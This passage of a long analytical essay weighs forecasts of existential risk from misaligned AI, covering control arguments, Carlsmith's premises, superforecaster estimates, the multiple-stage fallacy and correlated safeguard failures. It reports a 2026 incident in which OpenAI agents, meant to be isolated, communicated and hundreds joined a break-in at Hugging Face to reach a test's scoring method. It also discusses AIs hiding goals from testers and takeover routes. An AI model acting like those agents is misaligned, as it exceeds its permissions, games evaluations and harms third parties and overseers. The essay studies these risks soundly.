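A forecaster may doubt that developers will get an AI's goals right the first time and still expect them to fix the mistakes. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems should show most of the faults of stronger ones while the damage is still small. Developers then have time to learn from these faults, and a commercial reason to do so, since customers avoid products that misbehave.

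Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, so there are many opportunities to intervene after an AI has gained a new ability. They think people can control AI without aligning it and without a scientific breakthrough. For example, people can audit a system before they deploy it, then monitor it and step in when it behaves unexpectedly.

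Narayanan and Kapoor cite evidence from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They give safety as a major reason. One company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

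AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is the social network X, which in 2025 released an untested update of its chatbot. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours before the company took it offline. The company soon put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. People noticed the failure and reacted within hours, but only after the update was public, and the failure doesn't seem to have made the chatbot's users more cautious.

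The break-in at Hugging Face tested the same claim under more serious conditions. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

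The correction came before anything irreversible had happened. However, OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to trace it to its own agents, and by then the victim had already made the attack public. The delay mattered little here because the agents were after a test's scoring method, but a similar delay could matter a great deal if AIs were better at hiding and were pursuing something more valuable.

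Not everyone thinks the alarm that followed was justified. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of safety fears a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause, and argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern. If the earlier waves were exaggerated, that somewhat supports a low estimate of the risk. But alarms would also keep fading if warnings never led to lasting changes, and that would weaken any case for a low estimate that relies on people to correct failures.

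AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AIs are close to human level, but doubts that it will last. It compares the problem to computer security. A good password and some common sense will stop an ordinary criminal but not a determined national intelligence service. Intelligence services therefore don't rely on security alone, and work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal. For a much more capable AI, the equivalent of loyalty is alignment, so the second claim would depend on the first.

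One answer is that control only has to last long enough for early AIs to speed up research on alignment. Greenblatt considers this a real reason for hope, but he thinks the research might require the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years, while AIs would also be accelerating the development of more capable systems. He is "somewhat optimistic" if people can arrange a delay of one to three years at a critical point. A forecaster who uses this answer is therefore also predicting that companies or governments will slow down at that point.

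Early warning helps least against a gradual loss of human influence. When a firm or ministry hands a decision to an AI and gets better results, there is no failure to record or correct.

### Ability without decisive power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence would let an AI take over the world, even if it had bad goals and people didn't correct them in time. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and they think many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. For example, testing a drug on patients takes time however clever its inventor is, and laws and organisations change slowly. An AI cannot remove such limits by improving its own design.

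They divide the path from a new ability to its effects on society into four stages: developers create a model, developers turn it into products, users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could become superhuman at chess within hours because it could play against itself in simulation. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

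Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. More computation keeps producing better moves in chess, but they think most of the remaining error in forecasting an election comes from chance and that good teams are already close to the limit. The prediction about persuasion is narrow, so an AI's success in debates or fundraising is only indirect evidence about it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI would find it hard to reach power by planning or persuading better than everyone else.

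AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should happen to be at the level of today's best people. Someone in 1980 who placed it at the level of professional pundits would have been wrong, because researchers later identified superforecasters and then learned to combine many forecasts into better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit moves as data and tools improve, and that people will have those tools too, including AI. The disagreement is then about whether people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone.

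The two sides also read the evidence on adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. AI Futures Project cites another study, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. These figures date from 2025 or earlier. AI companies' revenue has grown enormously since, as Wiblin's review showed, but revenue doesn't measure how much control people have handed over to AI.

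Average adoption may be the wrong thing to measure when assessing existential risk. AI Futures Project expects the decisive uses to occur in AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital taking thirty years to adopt a diagnostic tool would not slow adoption in those places. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models in their own research. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers.

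AI companies matter most here because of recursive self-improvement, in which AIs develop better AIs, which then develop still better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even this would not remove the outside limits, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if people achieve recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeats that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

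In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their work from August 2026 as showing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes the two case studies behind this finding. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and Narayanan himself has said that AI's abilities in AI research are advancing very rapidly, so the finding gives some reassurance about 2026 but hardly any about the period to 2100.

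A forecaster who bases a low conditional risk on this framework also has to supply the probabilities, because *AI as Normal Technology* gives none and describes only what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome. Knowing the median doesn't tell us how bad the worst 2% of futures are, and a claim of 98.75% confidence depends on those futures. Narayanan and Kapoor would not want to supply the number either, since they consider estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable to guide policy. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. A person can agree with that and still think the research might instead show that the risk is real.

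The limits on power may also weaken over time. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026) that he expects AI to transform the world over decades, and a forecast to 2100 covers more than seven decades. He and Kapoor compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers, and they decline to predict what follows the world they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow initial effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. When machines took over muscle work, people moved to brain work, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what role is left for human brains once machines do that too. If the answer is very little, humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power.

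### Severe failures short of existential catastrophe

The last claim is that humanity would keep its long-term prospects even if AIs had done great damage or gained a great deal of power. One reason to expect this is that a hostile AI would have rivals. *Success without dignity* argues that aligning roughly human-level AIs could plausibly be easy, in which case aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones, but considers it equally possible that the problem will be "fiendishly hard". Belrose argues that good AIs should be able to keep rogue AIs under control because good people have more or less done the same with dangerous people for thousands of years. Critics responded with the examples of the transatlantic slave trade and the conquest of the Americas. Humanity as a whole survived those events, but the peoples who lost could not undo them.

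People might also be able to make a deal with a misaligned AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a hypothetical AI whose real goal is to make paperclips. If it is risk-averse, it prefers a small amount of resources for certain to a gamble on taking over the universe, so people could offer it resources in return for not rebelling. The paper expresses cautious optimism about training AIs to be risk-averse, because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. But an AI that was nearly certain to win would have much less reason to accept the deal, so this is a better defence against the first dangerous AIs than against later ones.

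No AI so far has come close to having the kind of power this claim is about, so the fact that people recovered from the incidents of 2025 and 2026 is almost no evidence for the claim.

The fourth claim is also harder to defend than it first looks, because a permanent loss of human influence counts as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. A forecaster who relies on the claim therefore has to expect that people would recover their influence after a severe failure. Many people find it implausible that an AI would hunt down every last human, and they may be right, but this would show only that some people would survive.

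### The futures that people with low estimates expect

In spring 2023, a user of an online forum asked people with low estimates of the conditional risk what they thought would happen in the other 90% to 99% of futures. The question drew thirteen answers. The respondents were self-selected and some were not optimists (one put the chance of dying because of AI this century at roughly 40%), so the answers are useful for the reasons they give but not as a poll.

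The most detailed answer describes a future in which AIs run the world peacefully. AI improves without sudden jumps, so researchers know roughly what to expect from each new system. Politicians regulate AI before it can take over, and companies spend billions on safety to pass government audits. Training mostly produces well-behaved AIs, and the remaining misalignment is slight. Competition then pushes people to automate almost every job, including management, which gives AIs effective control of the world. Human wages fall to nearly zero, but a large welfare state supports everyone who owns no capital, and most people are materially much better off than in 2023.

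This respondent relies on good goals and early correction and gives up the third claim, since AIs do gain decisive power in this account. Another respondent kept the third claim and listed several ways it might hold. AGI might remain too error-prone to conquer anyone, specialised systems might work so much better than general ones that people lose interest in building AGI, or a few early disasters might persuade the world to ban it. The respondent also noted that a copy of a flat-earther's mind running on a computer would count as AGI, but nobody would expect it to defeat humanity.

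Others gave more general reasons. One thought AGI would resemble a very intelligent person more than a machine that pursues a single goal at any cost, and that stories of doom need too many assumptions to be likely. Another was 99% confident that people would keep making a common-sense investment in control, 65% confident that this would be enough, and 70% confident that politics would then turn out acceptably. That came to about 45% for a good outcome, far below 98.75%, and the respondent added a little for futures in which the problem is harder and people try harder. The respondent asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

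Readers disagreed about whether the peaceful future counts as going well. The respondent who described it gave a single-digit percentage chance that AIs would suddenly take over and kill everyone, and a higher chance of human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. One reader asked how long biological humans would survive in such a world, and whether any group of them could still change civilization's direction. Another worried that even slightly misaligned AIs would destroy nearly all of the future's value.

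Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone who cares mainly about welfare can consider a world of rich, retired humans a success, while someone who thinks people should decide their own future sees humanity as dependent. The rest is a factual question about whether the loss of control is permanent. If people could take back control whenever they wanted, they would not have lost their influence for good, and the outcome would not be an existential catastrophe. Otherwise it would be one, however comfortable they were. A forecaster who thinks this future is the most likely one could put the conditional risk at 1% or well above 50% depending on how she answers, without changing her mind about anything that will happen.

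The person who asked the question concluded that people give low estimates because they don't know how hard alignment is, don't think like defenders, or want to sound respectable. That is too harsh, since several answers describe mechanisms that could work. But most of the answers explain why a good outcome is possible or likely, and very few try to explain why the chance of a bad one would be as low as one in eighty.

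### The confidence each claim needs

If the forecaster trusts only one of the four claims, she needs 98.75% confidence in it. If she trusts all of them to some degree, she can be less sure of each, because the chances that they fail multiply. The table gives two sets of beliefs that keep the chance of all four failing below her ceiling of 1.25%. After the first row, each figure assumes that the claims above it have failed.

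| Claim | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs have acceptable goals | 90% | 95% |
| If not, people notice and correct the failures in time | 70% | 70% |
| If not, the AIs still don't gain decisive power | 50% | 50% |
| If they do, humanity recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Remaining risk from misaligned AGI | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Neither forecaster is extremely confident about any single claim, but the figures in the later rows are harder to justify than they look because they are conditional. The 70% for correction applies only to AIs whose bad goals survived training, and these may include the AIs that are best at hiding such goals. The 50% for limits on power applies only to AIs that people have already failed to correct.

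The first forecaster has 0.05 percentage points left for misuse and for a gradual loss of influence, so she must be 99.95% confident that neither will cause an existential catastrophe. The second has 0.65 points left and must be 99.35% confident. Good alignment does almost nothing to justify this confidence. Both forecasters have to believe that people could not use AGI to gain decisive power any more easily than a rogue AI could, and that humanity will notice it is losing influence while it can still regain it.

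## Estimating the risk by multiplying steps

The two forecasters just compared reach a low risk by multiplying conditional probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do for AGI. Many published estimates of AI risk work the same way. For three events the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A and B)

The multiplication rule is exact and extends to any number of steps. If the result is wrong, some of the probabilities are wrong or a catastrophe doesn't require all the steps. The product can be surprisingly small even when every step is more likely than not. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%.

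### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Carlsmith considers a single route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that then seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

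Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to give their own probabilities for the same six premises. The table shows both sets of figures, with a running product for each.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
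| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

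Carlsmith gives only 40% to the premise that alignment is hard, because he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system actively deceives its testers. He is more pessimistic if alignment does turn out to be hard, since he expects careless developers to use the systems anyway and pressure everyone else to follow. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, so he doesn't assume that damage on that scale would lead to the disempowerment of humanity. But he puts the chance that it would at 40%, since a world that had let such damage happen would already be in serious trouble.

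Dividing the 5.1% by the 65% for the first premise gives a risk of about 8% if APS systems become feasible by 2070. This is not quite the same as the risk given AGI, because an APS system needs to excel only at some tasks. Carlsmith's overall figure is lower than 8% because he leaves a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070, not because he is confident that they would be safe.

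In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Earlier arrival of the technology can't account for the whole rise, because the product would have been only 7.9% even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else. He must have become more pessimistic about a later step or about routes outside the six premises. If he kept the first premise at 65%, his estimate of the risk conditional on that premise rose above 15%.

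He asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he used low and high figures that he found plausible, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, people might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate doesn't cover people misusing AI that they control.

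### The superforecasters' lower figure

The superforecasters give a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, meaning that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to build. Carlsmith gives 21%. The superforecasters' lower estimate of the overall risk comes entirely from the other three premises. If the first three are true, Carlsmith thinks there is a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' figures imply 0.5%.

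They disagree most about whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. This question, about recovery from severe failures, has the least evidence. They also differ on the final premise, at 40% against 95%. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, regards that gap as largely a matter of ethics, since the premise concerns how bad a future without human power would be. Anyone who counts a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe by definition has to put this premise at or near 100%, which raises the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

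When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters' median answer was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Both figures use the same dates and definitions, so those can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation may be that the median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's beliefs.

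The individual forecasts from September 2022 show how unreliable the product of medians is. At that stage, 21 superforecasters had worked alone, and their medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%. Their median estimate of the total was 0.3%, so the gap was in the opposite direction. They then discussed the questions as a group, and other superforecasters joined. The table shows the medians from the final round in May 2023.

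Some individuals also gave totals much higher than the product of their own steps. One superforecaster's steps multiply to about 0.4%, but the stated total was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, with a stated total of 5%. They may have included other routes to catastrophe in the total, or they may have set the probabilities of the later steps too low and noticed only when they thought about the outcome directly. Others were consistent, including one whose steps multiply to 7.8% and who stated a total of 7.7%.

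When Good Judgment also asked superforecasters about AGI directly, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control of it will destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives an overall risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, because AGI that arrives after 2070 can only add to the total.

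The different dates can fully explain how this fits with 1% by 2070, since the longer period leaves another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen. But that explanation implies that much of the danger comes late. If the whole 1% falls in futures with AGI, the risk by 2070 in those futures is 2.5%. The remaining 3.5 percentage points of the 6% must come after 2070 or by routes outside the six premises.

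Different definitions explain at least some of the gap between 80% for APS systems by 2070 and 40% for AGI by the same year. An AI could be better than any human at research and strategy, and so qualify as an APS system, but still be unable to do everything else people do. The APS premise also requires only that people could build such a system at a feasible cost, while the AGI question requires that AGI exists. Carlsmith accepts that the two figures are compatible but leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify a twofold gap.

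The superforecasters' answers therefore give three different numbers for the conditional risk. Multiplying the steps implies 0.26% if APS systems become feasible, the stated total implies 1.25%, and the direct question about AGI gives 6%, though for a much longer period. A critic could quote the group accurately to show either that superforecasters are relaxed about AI or that they are worried.

Carlsmith has moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments didn't persuade him, and he is unsure how far to defer to them on questions about the distant future, where their accuracy is less proven. But he treats their lower estimates as a reason to trust his own reasoning less.

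### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of step-by-step estimates often cite a failed political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out in *The multiple stage fallacy* that Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

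*Multiple stage fallacy*, a fuller account of the fallacy, accepts that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in August 2015. Silver's mistake was to assume that even after Trump had won every earlier stage, he would have at most an even chance at the next. The account lists three errors that make such estimates too low.

- Forecasters don't condition enough on the earlier steps. They may know that they should, but it is hard to imagine being surprised four times and to work out what one would then believe.
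- They leave out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to pass Silver's last stage.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, and small amounts of caution add up. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, all six will happen 74% of the time. A forecaster who cautiously writes 80% for each gets 26%.

Knowing about overconfidence can make the last error worse. By March, the market price corresponded to roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that the convention would then nominate him. A careful forecaster without a market to check against might have lowered both figures just because they sounded too bold.

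Conditioning too little matters most for the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment. To estimate that probability, a forecaster has to imagine a world where alignment was hard, people deployed the systems anyway, testing missed the problem or nobody acted on it, and AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, the institutions that would have to stop the AI have already failed several times. The right figure could still be 5%, since even very large disasters leave most human power intact. But a forecaster who bases the figure on a general impression of how well people cope with disasters has not conditioned on those failures.

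Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use the method at all, and he cites Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work as a terrible example. Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He concedes that full conditioning is hard and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he had made each of his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, and he saw no other plausible route to a successful revival. He also notes that businesses predict how many visitors will buy something by estimating the share who continue at each step and multiplying, which works much better than guessing the final number. However, businesses can check their figures against thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

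Estimating the outcome directly has its own risks. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting its conclusion without any, can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. For example, the single event "AI takes over the world" may require an AI to have suitable goals, conceal them, gain resources and defeat everyone who resists. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, mentions an alleged basic error of failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events, which errs in the opposite direction from the multiple-stage fallacy. This error makes a long story about the future seem too plausible.

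People can also inflate a probability by listing alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose somebody lists twenty ways for AI to destroy humanity's prospects and gives each 2%, because anything lower sounds overconfident. If only one of them can happen, the total is 40%, even if the true probability of most of them is close to zero. A longer list can therefore lower an estimate when the outcome requires every item, or raise it when the outcome requires only one.

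One way to test for the fallacy is to merge the steps and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith did this with a three-premise version, giving the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to a little under 5%, almost the same as before. He doesn't regard this as strong evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on superintelligence with Yudkowsky, gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%. They multiply to 77%, which he suspects is still too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Since he and Carlsmith used the same three steps, the number of steps can't explain why one got 77% and the other 5%. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether misaligned AI would defeat humanity. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's figure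 for when the technology arrives and kept his own figures for the other two premises, he would still get 59%.

### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, estimated the risk in five stages in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the stages in a reply. Each stage is another way humanity could avoid disaster.

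| Way to avoid disaster, if the ones above fail | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly the present training methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| More advanced alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| People notice dangerous behaviour and shut the AIs down | 60% | 40% |
| The AIs are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

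Multiplying the probabilities that each way of avoiding disaster fails gives a risk of 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents covers all time until the very distant future, so the estimate has no deadline. Dividing 2.6% by the 90% chance that people build them gives a conditional risk of 2.9%. The low overall figure therefore depends almost entirely on the ways to avoid disaster after these agents are built.

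The blogger denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He writes that he explicitly assumed the other stages had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thinks Silver's case was different because a candidate who had passed three stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that gives no warning might still be unable to kill everyone.

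Harms's reply accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. Its most convincing part concerns his 70% estimate that more advanced alignment methods would work. He supports this partly by saying that developers can use reinforcement learning to direct an AI's drives and can train it in many environments to make its friendliness more general. But these are present methods, and the 70% applies only if present methods have already failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages, which would make the combined chance of successful alignment 91%. The combined figure makes it clearer than two separate figures of 70% that this is a confident claim and needs strong evidence.

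Harms first took "present methods" to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A comment under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes the blogger's definition, which covers roughly all the methods in use now. That definition answers Harms's complaint that developers may stop using human feedback. But the broader definition also makes the double counting harder to defend, because the next stage then has to rely on methods developers don't use yet.

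Harms also uses multiplication to challenge the 60% chance that people will shut dangerous AIs down. A shutdown requires that the AIs behave alarmingly, people notice, governments unite against them, humanity wins, and the world then bans the technology almost permanently. If each of these steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%. The example shows that safety can depend on a chain of events just as catastrophe can, although Bentham's Bulldog could object that Harms is now the one listing stages. Dividing only one of the two outcomes into steps will bias the estimate.

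These objections greatly increase the total. Using 33% for the shutdown stage raises it from 2.6% to 4.3%. Halving the chance that advanced methods work, from 70% to 35%, would alone raise it to 5.6%, and making both changes gives 9.4%. All four totals, including the original 2.6%, are well above the 1.25% ceiling from the earlier example.

The remaining error is leaving out other routes to catastrophe, which matters even more for anyone who quotes the 2.6% as a low estimate of existential risk. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives 8% to people misusing an AI that obeys them. If the two dangers don't overlap, they add up to nearly 11%. Harms mentions further routes, including a single power-hungry AI among many aligned ones and a gradual process in which people can't compete without handing over control. A chain of steps that ends in takeover by misaligned AI can't show that the total risk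 from all these routes is low, however carefully its author conditions each step on the earlier ones.

Harms would prefer just two stages, one for whether people build superintelligence and one for whether things go well if they do. This would prevent the double counting and include every route. But the second probability would combine alignment, human response and the limits of an AI's power, so readers would find it hard to tell how each affected it. Estimating the detailed stages and then checking the result against the two-stage estimate would keep the advantages of both.

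### Safeguards that fail together

The double counting in the five stages is an example of a common problem with lists of safeguards. Suppose an AI company has four safeguards, each of which fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

Now suppose that 2% of the time, something defeats all four at once. An AI might recognise every kind of test and behave well until nobody can stop it, for example, or a government in an arms race might order the company to switch everything off. In the other 98% of cases, each safeguard still fails independently 20% of the time. The chance that all four fail is then:

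0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0016 = 0.0216, or about 2.2%

That is more than thirteen times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A fifth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to 2.03%. A forecaster who needs a risk below 1.25% could not get there by adding any number of safeguards that share the weakness, because the common cause alone contributes 2%.

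The company could easily miss the problem if it looked at each safeguard separately, because the common cause raises each one's failure rate only from 20% to 21.6%. The problem appears only in the conditional probabilities that a step-by-step estimate needs.

| Safeguard | Chance of failure if all are independent | Chance of failure with the common cause, given that the ones above failed |
|---|---|---|
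| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 47% |
| 4 | 20% | 77% |
| All four fail | 0.16% | 2.2% |

The chance of failure rises because each failure is evidence that the common cause is present. After three failures, that cause is much more likely than it was at the start, so the last safeguard will probably fail too. Silver's error was to ignore this effect and keep the same figure for the later stages, when the earlier results should have changed it.

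Bentham's Bulldog allows for some of this. He gives advanced alignment methods the same 70% as present ones, but he thinks humanity has only a 20% chance of surviving if everything else fails. Whether he allows for enough depends on how likely he thinks it is that a single cause could defeat several stages. An AI that is good at hiding its goals could pass present training, fool researchers testing more advanced methods, and avoid giving the warning that would make people shut it down. If he gave such an AI a 5% chance of appearing and an 80% chance of then defeating humanity, it alone would contribute 4% to the overall risk, more than his entire estimate for misalignment.

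A common cause can also make several safeguards succeed at the same time. Strong evidence that an AI has good goals would make early correction easier and a takeover less likely. But a forecaster who relies on several layers of protection needs at least one to work whenever the others fail, so her estimate depends on whether they would all fail together.

### Using ranges instead of single figures

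An entry in an essay contest on AI risk used Carlsmith's steps to argue that most estimates are too high because they ignore uncertainty about the steps. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The respondents' single figures implied a risk from out-of-control AGI of between 10% and 50%. He then treated the answers to each question as a range of possible values, repeatedly drew a value from each range, and multiplied the values together. This gave a headline risk of 1.6%, and more than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%.

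Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. This gives four equally likely combinations.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 3% | 33% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 33% | 10.89% |

In three of the four worlds, the risk is below 1%. One low figure is enough to make the product low, so low-risk worlds are more common than high-risk ones. The essay's 1.6% reflects this because it is a kind of geometric mean, which gives very small values much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the four-world example, the geometric mean of the risks is about 1%.

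Critics replied that a person who is uncertain about a probability still has a single probability for the event. Someone who is equally unsure which of the four worlds she lives in should put her risk at the average of the last column, which is 3.24%. The ranges make no difference, because she gets the same answer by averaging each step to 18% and then multiplying 18% by 18%. One critic also noted that the essay's results give a 7.6% chance of being in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% of 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure.

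The author defended the approach with the example of a buyer who hears that houses in an area have a 10% risk of fire each year. She later learns that an incompetent electrician wired some of them, and that those houses have a 50% risk while the rest have a 1% risk. She now has good reason to find out who wired her house, and the same advice is useful for anyone funding research on AI risk. But until she finds out, her risk is still the average, which is 10% if there is about an 18% chance that the bad electrician did the work. No insurer would base her policy on the 1% risk that applies to most houses.

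The critics allowed that a geometric mean might be a good way to combine the opinions of several people who disagree. Forecasters can study how accurate it is for groups on questions whose outcomes are known. But that accuracy doesn't give a person who already has her own probabilities a reason to lower their product.

Uncertainty about the steps can even raise the risk if the same unknown fact affects several of them. Suppose the two steps in the example are equally likely to be both at 3% or both at 33%, perhaps because both depend on how hard alignment is. The average risk is then 5.49% instead of 3.24%. To lower the original 3.24% to 1%, the forecaster would need evidence that reduces the chance of each 33% figure from 50% to about 23%.

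## When the two figures refer to different events or dates

The ceiling on the conditional risk applies only to the events and dates in the two figures. A forecaster might give AGI a 90% chance, meaning software that does office work well, and catastrophe a 0.1% chance, meaning the death of every human before 2100. Dividing the second figure by the first still gives a correct ceiling, but we can infer little from it about the risk she would assign to a more powerful AI, a disaster with survivors, or a catastrophe after 2100.

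### Two groups that agreed about AI but not about catastrophe

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

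The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

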